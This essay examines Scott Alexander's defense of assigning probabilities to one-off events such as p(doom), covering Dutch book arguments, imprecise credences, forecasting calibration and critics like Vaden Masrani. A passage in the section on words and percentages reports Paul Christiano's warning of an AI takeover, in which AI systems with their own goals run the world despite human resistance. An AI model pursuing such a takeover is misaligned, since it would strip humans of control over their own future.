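# Scott Alexander's defense of probabilities for one-off events such as p(doom)

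## The essay and what it means to give a one-off event a probability

A one-off event is one that nobody can repeat under the same conditions, so nobody can observe how often it happens. The 2024 American presidential election was a one-off event, and the first human landing on Mars would be another. People often give such events probabilities, and philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about what those numbers could mean. In recent years the disagreement has centred on the destruction of humanity by artificial intelligence, because well-known researchers now state publicly how likely they think it is.

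In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends giving probabilities to one-off events. The essay dates from early spring 2024, and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast released a reading of it on 5 April. Alexander wrote it in response to a renewed argument on social media. He does not name anyone who took part, and he says wearily that he keeps getting into this fight.

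### The objection and five replies

Alexander states the opposing case first. An urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones. The probability of drawing a white ball is 40%, and anyone who doubts it can draw 100 balls and will find that close to 40 of them are white. Now someone announces a 45% probability that people will land on Mars before 2050. No urn stands behind that figure. A person who gave it as 45.11782% would sound unhinged, although for a suitable urn such a number could be exactly right, and one could prove it. So why is a plain 45% any more respectable? The critic suspects that the speaker made it up. (The 45% belongs to the objection; Alexander's own figure for Mars is 66%.)

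He has five arguments in reply:

1. Percentages are convenient language, because everyone already accepts phrases like "very unlikely" and a number does the same job with a hundred grades in place of a few vague ones.
2. A probability describes the balance between outcomes and need not convey how much the speaker knows, which is why a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias both get 50%.
3. Some forecasters, such as the team Samotsvety, produce numbers that behave in every practical respect like the chance of the event, so there is no good reason to call them anything else.
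4. A probability is the output of reasoning, good or bad, and therefore no substitute for it.
5. AI is harder to model than rockets or politics, but a number is still the best way to express even a lightly held opinion about it.

### Frequencies, credences and p(doom)

The objection assumes that a probability must be a *frequentist probability*, the share of cases in which an outcome occurs over many repetitions. Draws from the urn have such a probability because anybody can put the balls back and keep drawing. A Mars landing before 2050 does not, since the years up to 2050 will happen only once and the frequency of landings over that single trial will be either 0 or 1, not 0.45.

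A forecaster can try to find a frequency for a one-off event by looking at a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases. The share of those cases in which the outcome occurred is the base rate. For a Mars landing, the class might be space projects with announced dates, counting those that met them, or first crewed landings on another world, a class whose only member is the 1969 Moon landing. These classes may give different base rates, and counting more cases won't show which class is right. The obvious class for AI is past technologies. None of them has destroyed the world, and Alexander accepts this as a reason to start with a low estimate, but he denies that AI is a typical member of the class.

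A *credence*, or subjective probability, is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, quotes the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who wrote in 1847 that by degree of probability we mean, "or ought to mean, degree of belief". If 45% for Mars is a credence, it doesn't require repetitions, because it describes the speaker's opinion, and a speaker can have an opinion about something that happens once. But if the number is only an opinion, it is unclear why it should follow the same mathematical rules as the probabilities of draws from an urn.

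*P(doom)* is a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, a largely online movement concerned with clear reasoning and, from early on, the dangers of AI. According to Wikipedia's *P(doom)*, the term became prominent in 2023, after OpenAI had released its language model GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, had begun to warn of the risks. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer, says that a p(doom) of 20% does not mean that doom has happened 20% of the time in some reference class.

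Definitions and time frames for p(doom) vary a good deal. Alexander gives a 20% probability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100. He also cites Bengio's estimate of 20%, but that is for a global catastrophe caused by AI, which humanity might survive.

### The Dutch book

The classical argument that credences should follow the rules of probability comes from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, writing in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who arrived at it independently. Both tied belief to betting. De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event by the price at which that person would either buy or sell a bet on it. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if people land on Mars by 2050. Someone equally willing to buy or sell it for 45 cents has a credence of 0.45 that people will land there by then.

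If someone will pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on "Mars landing by 2050" and another 60 cents for a $1 ticket on "no landing", a bookmaker can sell this person both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay out $1, so the buyer loses 20 cents whether or not the landing happens.

| What happens | Ticket on "landing" | Ticket on "no landing" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing by 2050 | +40 cents | −60 cents | −20 cents |
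| No landing by 2050 | −60 cents | +40 cents | −20 cents |

A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a *Dutch book*. If the two tickets cost p and q dollars, someone who buys both ends up with 1 − (p + q) dollars in either case, which is a loss whenever the prices add up to more than 1. Prices that add up to less than 1 also allow a guaranteed loss. If the person values the tickets at 30 and 50 cents, the bookmaker can buy both from them for 80 cents and collect a dollar when one pays, so the person again loses 20 cents. The person can avoid both losses only if the prices add up to exactly 1.

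The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general theorem for three rules: credences lie between 0 and 1; a logical truth gets 1; and if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. If someone's credences break a rule, a bookmaker can combine bets that each look fair at that person's own prices but together guarantee them a loss. Kemeny and Lehman proved the converse in 1955, showing that if someone's credences follow the rules, no finite set of such bets can guarantee them a loss. De Finetti called credences of this kind *coherent*.

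An incoherent person can avoid every loss by declining to bet, and may even come out ahead, so the Dutch book argument shouldn't be read as financial advice. Someone who would buy both Mars tickets at 60 cents each would, by de Finetti's definition, also sell both at that price, for a certain gain of 20 cents. Hájek used this symmetry to build a mock "Czech Book" argument for incoherence, then showed how a more careful version of the Dutch book argument avoids the problem. Ramsey gave a better diagnosis, which is that the person values the same thing at two different prices. The two tickets together always pay exactly a dollar, but the person in the example values that dollar at $1.20 as a pair of bets and at $1 as a banknote. Ramsey thought it absurd for anyone's choices to depend on how an offer is put.

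Credences should be consistent with one another. A person who gives 50% to a Mars landing by 2040 and 40% to one by 2050 has made a mistake, because every landing by 2040 is also a landing by 2050. Likewise, nobody should give extinction through AI by 2100 a higher probability than global catastrophe through AI by 2100. But a p(doom) of 0.001%, 20% or 95% is consistent as long as the speaker gives the remainder to the alternative, so the Dutch book argument can't distinguish an accurate forecaster from a consistent but inaccurate one. Hájek points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that one could be certain that a particular sentence rules the universe and still be coherent. He writes that this sort of subjectivism lacks "an analogue of truth", some way to judge against the world whether one coherent set of credences is better than another.

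The betting definition also works poorly for extinction. A ticket that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless at the moment it pays, so even a person certain of doom has no reason to pay a cent for it. (Hájek mentions a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended.) The usual fix is to ask which odds a person regards as fair to both sides, whether or not anyone bets. This saves the definition but gives up much of its appeal, which was that one could infer a person's credence from their behavior.

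### Must a belief carry a number?

*The Credence Assumption*, by the machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani, disputes the argument that we *must* assign probabilities to claims about the far future to avoid a Dutch book. Masrani agrees that someone who gives a probability of 0.9 to an absurd claim about the actor Jon Hamm and 0.9 to its negation will lose money. But he argues that a bookmaker can only exploit people this way if they have assigned probabilities in the first place.

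Masrani locates the hidden premise in Cox's theorem, a result that Bayesians often use to derive the rules of probability. By that theorem any measure of belief has the same structure as a probability, given three assumptions:

1. The strength of a belief is a real number.
2. The strength of belief in "not P" depends only on the strength of belief in P.
3. The strength of belief in "P and Q" depends only on the strength of belief in Q and of belief in P given Q.

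He calls the first of these the credence assumption and declines to make it. He argues that no law of nature requires it, and that without it the supposed laws of rationality no longer apply. For important decisions, he prefers to come up with options and subject them to criticism, a method he takes from critical rationalism, the school of the philosopher Karl Popper.

The betting argument does not derive from Cox's theorem or use it, since Ramsey and de Finetti made the argument well before Cox published in 1946. But it still assumes that a degree of belief is a single number. Hájek concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the betting definition presupposes exactly one fair price for each bet and that this "may fail", because people may refuse to bet, or may buy only below 30 cents and sell only above 50. Using single numbers also means that any two claims can be ranked.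 A Mars landing by 2050 would have to be more likely than a cure for Alzheimer's disease by 2040, less likely, or equally likely, and many people have no such ranking.

One answer is that people reveal their credences whenever they act. Ramsey regarded every decision as a kind of bet, and he found a way to derive credences from preferences without a bookmaker. Suppose a person is indifferent between having A for certain and a gamble that yields B if some claim X is true and C if it is false. Writing u for how much the person values each outcome, the credence in X is

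P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

If A is worth 45 on a scale where B is worth 100 and C is worth 0, the credence is 0.45.

Alexander had made a similar, informal argument in an older post, which Masrani quotes and disputes in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*. In his example, NASA warns the president that a flying saucer will land within a day. The president has no model of alien visits, yet would probably alert the military and would not alert banana plantations. Alexander infers that the president considers the aliens more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. Masrani replies that the president would think of several options, discard the silly ones and have advisers criticize the rest, all without using probabilities.

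Alexander's argument is the stronger one up to a point. The only apparent flaw in the banana plan is that bananas are unlikely to matter, which is a judgment of likelihood. But someone can make that judgment without having a number in mind. If only money counts, a government that spends $30 million on a precaution against a $100 million loss acts as though the loss were at least 30% likely, but an observer can't infer a more exact probability. Ramsey's formula gives an exact figure only for someone with settled preferences among all the relevant gambles. A person who lacks credences will usually lack those preferences too, so the formula still relies on the assumption Masrani disputes.

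The best reply to Masrani therefore concedes that nobody has to hold a credence about Mars or AI. Anyone who does state one has to be consistent, and whether it was worth stating depends on what the speaker and listeners can do with it. Masrani could accept much of this. His own research is in Bayesian methods, and he writes in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, "I ain't no frequentist!" He considers probability a useful tool in some circumstances, but he rejects numbers that aren't constrained by any data, real or simulated.

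Alexander's case for giving probabilities to one-off events is practical. If the leader of a team of experts thinks a Mars landing by 2050 is very unlikely, saying "about 5%" will tell the space agencies more than saying "very unlikely". This could hold even if every argument from sure losses failed, and the essay uses neither the Dutch book argument nor any theorem from Ramsey, de Finetti or Cox. Alexander comes closest to claiming an obligation when he says that someone with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should be at 50%, but he gives no proof. Masrani and Ben Chugg had to answer the essay's five arguments one by one in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024), an episode of their podcast Increments.

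## What a single number says about how much you know

### Words and percentages

Alexander first argues that percentages convey likelihood more precisely than words. People are very unlikely to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but one can just about imagine a lucky run of events that gets them to Pluto, while reaching Andromeda would require overturning known physics. A speaker could mark the difference with a phrase such as "extraordinarily unlikely bordering on impossible", but listeners might not all rank such phrases in the same order, whereas the order of percentages is fixed. "Unlikely" also covers both a 5% and a 25% chance of reaching Mars, though some space agencies would act differently on the two. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander compares the listener's position to a game of Twenty Questions.

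Vague phrases can do damage. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, an adviser wrote that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. According to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, which takes the story from a book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, the adviser meant 25%, but President Kennedy understood something more hopeful. One remedy is to fix what the words mean. In *AIS terminology proposal*, Egg Syntax (2024) urged AI safety researchers to adopt standard terms for ranges of probability. Such terms work only for readers who know the definitions, though. Climate scientists already have a standard list that defines "very likely" as above 90%, but readers tend to put the phrase at 65 to 75%.

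In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, Christiano meant that AI systems with goals of their own would run the world, and that people trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported the warning without a figure, so a reader could have taken "high" to mean 15% or 80%. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reported that Christiano had put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible, and that he hoped governments would reduce it.

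Christiano also told the Toronto audience that there was "meaningful risk" within six to twelve months. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how much, he answered "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more if developers take no precautions that would slow them down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Constantin (2026) quoted the answer in full, but the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, was firmer than the answer, since Christiano had only chosen between two orders of magnitude.

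Later that month Patel hosted Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They discussed an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research, the research yields better systems, and the cycle continues until AI outdoes every human expert. The summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) puts Erdil at around 20% for such an explosion before 2029 and Kokotajlo above 50%. Erdil considers the evidence too weak for "high credence". Christiano called something like 10% a "pretty severe risk". Both phrases are natural, because "risk" mixes how likely a thing is with how bad it would be, but nobody could tell from the words alone that Christiano's number was the smaller one.

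A percentage doesn't help a listener who mistakes which event it refers to. Christiano's 10% is for a takeover, and humanity might go through an intelligence explosion without one. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people may be timing when they talk about AI timelines, from the first system with some ability to the death of every human. The Christiano estimate closest to Erdil's 20% over about three years is a chance of perhaps one in three that superintelligence, AI much better than humans at almost everything, arrives within a year if nobody slows down. Here the two plainly disagree about the pace of AI.

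### Declining to give a number

Liron Shapira, a software entrepreneur, asks every guest on his podcast Doom Debates for a p(doom). In 2024 he asked Masrani and Ben Chugg, the hosts of Increments, and both declined. Chugg said any figure he gave would be a gut feeling that changed from day to day, and he wouldn't bet on it. Masrani has a rule against putting numbers on beliefs, because numbers lead people to compare things they shouldn't. Their favorite example is *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten, and lists it alongside natural risks, such as one in a million for an asteroid. Astronomers can count asteroids and model their orbits, but no such data exist for superintelligence, so Masrani thinks "probability" means two different things in Ord's list.

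Yet Masrani did tell Shapira how likely he thought doom was. He put it in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. Asked whether humanity's next hundred years felt like a solid bridge or a rickety one, he chose solid, then agreed that he wouldn't have chosen it on the worst evening of the Cuban missile crisis. These are comparisons too, and the one with the Rapture is bolder than anything in Ord's list. A listener who gives the Rapture no chance will conclude that Masrani's p(doom) is zero or close to it. "Solid" is harder to interpret, since it could describe a bridge with a 1% chance of collapse or a one-in-a-billion chance. A number would have shown which he meant, but Masrani had already declined to give even a rough one. When Shapira asked whether the chance of extinction was above one in a million, he replied that numbers are meaningless.

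The critic doesn't object to grading beliefs. He is happy with surveys that ask how strongly people agree on a scale of five or ten points, but objects when someone uses a hundred-point scale and calls the result a probability. The dispute about language is therefore mostly over how many grades there are and what to call them. The complaint about Ord's asteroid figure still stands, though. A great deal of evidence supports that figure and very little supports the one it is compared with, yet they look alike on the page. Alexander replies that a probability doesn't need to show this difference.

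### Three coins

Alexander asks for the probability of heads in three cases: a fair coin, a coin that you suspect is biased without knowing to which side, and a process that may not be a coin. It could be a die, a roulette wheel or a presidential election. Someone has sorted its outcomes into two bins and named one "heads", and you don't know which. The answer is 50% in all three cases, although you know far more about the fair coin than about the mystery process.

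Alexander points out that in ordinary speech, people accept identical answers backed by very different amounts of evidence. For example, the answer is "no" both to whether vaccines cause autism and to whether drinking monkey blood does. Dozens of excellent studies support the first answer, while the second rests on the fact that nobody has ever proposed the link and it would be strange if it were true. He would put both at 0.001%, and anyone who wants to know the reasons for the figure can ask.

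Chugg and Masrani discuss this argument in episode 69 of Increments. In their episode notes, they call it "insane" that 50% should mean both "equally likely" and "I have no effing idea". Alexander had accused the opponents of probabilities of crippling people's ability to communicate, and the hosts accuse him of the same thing.

The statistician William M. Briggs, who rejects much of what both sides believe about probability, agrees with Alexander that a single probability doesn't show how much someone knows. In Briggs (2024), *Probability Is Not Frequentist, Nor Math, Nor Real, Nor Subjective*, a probability is a logical relation between a claim and some chosen evidence, and once both are chosen, the answer is as fixed as in a school algebra problem. Suppose one person studies county polls, demographic trends and local economies and puts the probability that Joe Biden wins in 2024 at 1/2.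 Briggs, using only the premise that two men are running and one must win, also gets 1/2. He calls the first body of evidence strong and his own "pathetic", but both give the same probability.

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, but a person's other probabilities can. For example, suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has a chance of heads that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 (a uniform prior). The probability of heads on the first flip is 50% for both coins, but if that flip lands heads, the probability of heads on the next flip rises only for the second coin.

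| | Fair coin | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads on the first two tosses | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads on the first ten tosses | 1/1,024 | 1/11 |
| Heads on the next toss, after 8 heads in 10 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

For the fair coin, earlier tosses are irrelevant. For the other, they are evidence about the bias. If the coin's chance of heads is x, two heads running have the probability x², and the average of x² over all values from 0 to 1 is

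∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/3.

After k heads in n tosses of the coin of unknown bias, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2), a formula that goes back to Laplace. Eight heads in ten tosses give 9/12, or 75%. The formula also explains the 1/3 probability of two heads in a row, because the first toss comes up heads with probability 1/2, and a head raises the probability for the next one to 2/3. A ticket that pays $1 if the first toss is heads is worth 50 cents for either coin. If it pays only when the first two tosses are both heads, it is worth 25 cents for the fair coin and about 33 cents for the coin of unknown bias.

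The hosts of Increments are therefore right that "50%" by itself leaves out something a listener may need. But probability theory can express what is missing as a conditional probability, which is the credence a person would have in one thing on learning another. Alexander concedes too much when he says that it isn't the job of probability theory to report how much work went into an estimate. Although conditional probabilities can't show the hours of work, they can show how the estimate would change in response to evidence.

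This also bears on "meta-probabilities", or probabilities of probabilities. Some critics demand them, but Alexander dismisses the idea as abstruse and not even well defined outside a few toy situations. The coin example doesn't refute him, because its uniform prior is a meta-probability in a toy situation. With AI, there is no comparable unknown bias to average over. Conditional probabilities, however, need neither a bias nor repeated trials. Anyone with a p(doom) of 20% can say what it would become if governments halted the largest training runs, or if a new system deceived its testers. Christiano's coin-flip estimate was already conditional, since it assumed development at full speed.

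The name for what the two coins don't share is *resilience*, meaning how little a credence would move if new evidence came in. Alexander's own medical example shows it well. Suppose a careful new study finds that monkey blood causes autism, and that such a study would report an effect 80% of the time if there were one and 1% of the time if there weren't. The result is 80 times as likely if the effect is real, and it lifts the credence from 0.001% to about 0.08%. A similar study of vaccines should move the credence much less. If vaccines did cause autism, the effect must have escaped dozens of good studies, and whatever hid it from them would probably hide it from the next one as well. A positive result might then be only twice as likely if the effect is real, which gets the credence to 0.002%. (The percentages for the studies are invented; the direction of the difference doesn't depend on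 them.)

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, advises someone whose best guess is 0.37 to state 0.37 and add that an hour's thought might move it up or down by a factor of two. (For a coherent speaker, down must then be twice as likely as up, or the expected credence after the hour would differ from the present one.) Blurring the guess to "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" out of modesty throws information away. But listeners take precision as a sign of expertise. Most people will assume that someone who says 37% has grounds for saying 37 rather than 40, and headline writers will drop the remark about the hour's thought. Still, the advice answers the complaint about Ord's list better than giving the numbers alone does, because Ord can keep one in ten for AI next to one in a million for asteroids and say which of them a year of research might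 overturn.

### Fifty percent for the ignorant

Alexander makes a stronger claim in his fifth argument, that a person with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should give it a 50% probability. This case lacks the symmetry that justified 50% for the mystery process, though the two look similar.

Suppose the process lands in one of its bins 90% of the time. You don't know whether that bin is "heads" or "tails", so your probability of heads is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1, which is again 50%. Any other bias would also give 50%, because you don't know which label belongs to which bin. But you do know what "AI destroys the world" and "AI does not destroy the world" mean, and swapping them changes the question. You could restore the symmetry by writing the two sentences on two cards, shuffling them and drawing one face down. The drawn card would be true with probability 50%, whether p(doom)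 were 1% or 99%.

Without the symmetry, the claim has to rest on the *principle of indifference*: if you have no reason to favor any of several possibilities, give them all the same probability. The result depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Destruction gets 1/2 if the options are destruction and no destruction, but 1/3 if they are no great harm from AI, a catastrophe that humanity survives, and destruction. Treating every question as yes-or-no leads to the kind of incoherence that a Dutch book exploits. Only one of AI, nuclear war and an engineered pandemic can be the first thing to wipe out humanity, but someone equally ignorant about all three would have to give each of them 50%, or 150% altogether.

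Bas van Fraassen's box factory is a tidier version of this problem. If all you know about a factory is that it makes cubes with edges of up to 2 centimeters, how likely is the next cube to have an edge of 1 centimeter or less? The answer is 1/2 if you spread your credence evenly over the possible edge lengths, 1/4 if you spread it over the areas of a face (0 to 4 square centimeters), and 1/8 if you spread it over the volumes (0 to 8 cubic centimeters), even though the cube is the same in each case. Bradley (2022) holds in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that rational credence shouldn't depend on irrelevant differences in how a problem is presented, and argues that credences without a single exact value meet this demand better than ordinary ones.

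### A range instead of a point

The usual form of that proposal, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), represents a person's opinion by a set of probability functions. The set is like a committee whose members each have exact and coherent credences, while the committee as a whole has only a range. Every member gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. When the committee represents complete ignorance about AI, its members' credences cover everything from 0 to 100%. This represents "equally likely" and "no idea" differently, as the hosts of Increments wanted, although they think beliefs of this sort shouldn't have probabilities at all.

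Ranges can also explain choices that a single probability can't. In a problem Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse. A person who uses ranges gives red a probability of exactly 1/3 and blue a range from 0 to 2/3, and can prefer the bets whose odds are known.

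Being undecided in this way is different from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between two tickets will switch for an extra cent. But if they can't choose between a ticket on a Mars landing by 2050 and one on a cure for Alzheimer's disease by 2040, adding a cent to one of them usually won't settle it.

A range of probabilities is harder to act on than a single number. The $30 million precaution against a $100 million loss is worth buying when the loss is more than 30% likely. A government with a credence of 20% would decline it, and one with a credence of 40% would buy it. A government whose range runs from 10% to 50% needs a further rule, such as acting on the highest probability in its range. That rule is workable for narrow ranges. But a government that knows nothing has a range from 0% to 100%, so the rule would have it treat disaster as certain and buy almost any precaution against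 almost anything.

The philosopher Adam Elga found a sharper problem with using a range of probabilities. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. With any single probability, at least one bet looks good, because the first is favorable below 60% and the second above 40%. With a range from 10% to 80%, each bet looks bad at some probabilities in the range, so under a permissive rule you may turn down both and miss the guaranteed profit. You could treat the bets as a package, but then your answer to the second depends on what you did about the first, even though that choice has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

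Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* also discusses a problem with learning, in which a set that admits every credence compatible with the evidence hardly responds to new evidence. Suppose each credence in the set belongs to a member of a committee watching a coin of unknown bias. One member starts out as sure of tails as if a thousand tosses had already shown it, and after 8 heads in 10 tosses still puts the chance of heads below 1%. Another starts out equally sure of heads, so the committee's range, which began at 0 to 100%, barely moves. If no member's starting opinion carries more weight than two tosses would, the same ten tosses narrow the range to between 67% and 83%. Bradley argues that inertia is no problem for a large class of imprecise credences, but somebody has to decide which starting opinions to exclude, and a person with truly no knowledge has no basis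 for deciding.

Alexander doesn't think anyone knows nothing about such a question. He brings up the 50% that zero knowledge would imply so that readers will object, then tells them they object because they know quite a lot, including the record of past technologies and the eons the world has already lasted. His own 20% doesn't rely on the principle of indifference, and he could drop the claim about zero knowledge without changing his estimate. The facts he lists do rule out answering with the full range from 0 to 100%, though they don't obviously lead to one point inside it. His advice to name a specific point is for people who have settled on one, and Erdil apparently hadn't. In the debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion at "10-20%", and Patel kept only the upper end for the summary.

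## Whether forecasting records give one-off probabilities a meaning

A person can settle on one point in that range, keep it consistent with every other credence, and still be a hopeless forecaster. Alexander's third argument is about people who forecast well and have the record to prove it. Samotsvety is a team that wins forecasting contests, makes money on prediction markets and advises businesses. Suppose, he writes in his Astral Codex Ten essay, that a client asks whether Joe Biden will face impeachment, and the team answers 17%. Alexander lists four properties of that number:

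1. It is calibrated. Of the things Samotsvety gives 17%, about 17% happen.
2. Prediction markets, experts and other top forecasters, working independently, would come out close to it.
3. It rises when something makes impeachment more likely and falls when something makes it less likely, by amounts most people find reasonable.
4. It pays. An oil trader who treats the chance as 17% will do better over the long run than one who guesses at random or always adds five points.

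Numbers like 38% don't have these properties, and Alexander thinks a number that does is best called "the chance of the thing happening". In his view, anyone who grants all four properties and still objects must be objecting on metaphysical grounds, and he offers such people another word, "shmrobability". He applies it to the 17% for impeachment and to his own figures for Mars (66%) and AI (20%), and asks readers to treat all three exactly like probabilities. Only the impeachment figure comes with the kind of record he has described.

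### Scoring a forecaster

Suppose Samotsvety gives 17% to 100 different events, and 17 of them happen. The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over forecasts. Lower is better. The gap is 0.83 for the events that happened and 0.17 for the rest, so the score is

0.17 × 0.83² + 0.83 × 0.17² = 0.141.

The team would have scored 0.142 by saying 20% every time, 0.185 by saying 38%, and 0.577 by saying 83%. Someone who says p for all 100 events scores 0.141 + (p − 0.17)², so 17% is the best single number to give. Calculating this doesn't require repeating any of the events. Even if one is an impeachment and another an election in Nepal, the record as a whole has a frequency, which the impeachment alone lacks.

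Telling similar probabilities apart takes a long record, though. If 100 events each have a 17% chance, luck typically moves the number that happen about four above or below 17, so distinguishing 17% from 20% with any confidence takes more than 600 forecasts. A single outcome is very little evidence of which forecast was better. Biden left office without being impeached, so a forecaster who had said 1% would have scored better on that question than one who had said 17%, even if 17% was the better forecast.

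Calibration also has a more basic limit, which is that it can't establish which of several probabilities is "the" chance of an event. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. One forecaster knows only the local climate and says 30% every day. Another studies the pressure maps and says 60% on 40 of the days, 24 of which are rainy, and 10% on the other 60, 6 of which are rainy. Both are perfectly calibrated, with Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.15, even though on some days one says 30% and the other 60%. A clairvoyant who said 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the others would be calibrated too, with a score of 0.

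The benefit of acting on a forecast is more informative here than calibration. A farmer will do better with the forecaster who reads the maps, but that only makes 60% better than the other numbers available. Alexander more or less grants this when he says that hedge funds would pay well for a number that worked even better than Samotsvety's. If such a number could exist, 17% is a credence with a good record behind it, a good summary of the evidence Samotsvety had, and someone with more evidence could properly give a different number. It is just as useful to a client, and Alexander is right that an objector who accepts the record has little left to argue about except whether to call the number a probability.

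### How much detail the numbers can carry

The best historical evidence on precision comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research program that competed in forecasting tournaments run by an American intelligence agency. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues analyzed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 of the project's volunteers made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. Typical questions were whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date or China's growth would exceed a certain rate. The project called its top 2% of performers each year *superforecasters*.

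Friedman and colleagues tested how these forecasters would have scored if they had used words instead of numbers. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins, moved each forecast to the midpoint of its bin, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. Two bins correspond to phrases like "we judge that", which mean only that something is more likely than not. Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to a list of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, with the median in brackets.

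| Rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bins | 31% (22%) | 15% (10%) | 562% (142%) |
| 3 bins | 12% (7%) | 6% (4%) | 236% (55%) |
| 7 bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 40% (10%) |

The very large averages for superforecasters are partly an effect of their low starting scores. Someone who says 2% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004, and rounding the forecast to 25% raises that to 0.0625, about 156 times as much. The medians are a better guide, and they still show that vague language reduces accuracy most for the best forecasters. With seven bins, nearly all of the lost accuracy came at the ends of the scale. Rounding made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average for forecasts in the lowest and highest bins, but only 1.8% worse for those around 50%. This matters for p(doom) because the lowest bin runs from 0 to 14%,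 so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.4% and someone who puts it at 12% would both call it "remote".

The study gives less support to Alexander's scale of a hundred grades. He says that even the last digit of a superforecaster's 23% adds information. Friedman and colleagues estimated how many bins each person could use before finer ones stopped making a detectable difference. The average superforecaster could use about 11, which is about as fine as rounding to the nearest ten percent, though the true number may be higher because the test was deliberately conservative. Most people in the tournament could use far fewer.

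An hour of training in probability helped people use finer distinctions, while education and skill with numbers made almost no difference once Friedman and colleagues took accuracy into account. They also found the benefit of precision across regions, topics and time horizons. But people made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data cannot support conclusions about forecasts several years out.

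### No record for extinction

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026), an essay against p(doom), focuses mainly on that gap. It argues that calibration is a property of a forecaster's overall policy, never of a single estimate. A superforecaster's 17% for a ceasefire is useful because the same person has said 17% about hundreds of other things, and roughly 17% of them happened. Superforecasters build such records on questions that resolve soon and resemble past events, so they can correct themselves along the way. Nobody has a comparable set of forecasts about extinction, so a superb record on elections "tells us nothing" about whether someone's p(doom) is any good.

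Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project moved between very different subjects and still benefited from giving precise probabilities, so some of their skill must be general. It is an open question whether that skill holds over decades, and some people within forecasting have doubted it. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, listed reasons why excellent forecasters are an "imperfect fit" for long-term questions about AI.

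Alexander has since accepted much of this. In July 2026 he used two AI forecasting systems to estimate how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. The estimates were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander admits in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that this was awkward, because his movement was putting its money and energy into getting such a treaty. He didn't change course, because he decided that the question was probably outside the range of things these systems are good at, since there is less data on how superforecasters of any kind handle "long-term, society-wide, and truly weird events". Human extinction by 2100 fits that description at least as well as the treaty does. By his own standard, then, Samotsvety's success with impeachments can't show that his 20% is reliable, and that estimate has to rest on his reasons for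 it.

Cosmos Institute makes a similar complaint about "shmrobability". If the number is only a rough heuristic, people should stop using it to calculate expected values. If it is a serious input to policy, it should meet the same standards as other serious inputs. On this view, the new word lets Alexander keep the practical uses of probability after giving up the test that justified them. The complaint is fair for the 20% but wrong for the 17%, because Alexander coined the word for someone who already accepts that Samotsvety's numbers pass the test. He extends it to Mars and AI only in the next sentence.

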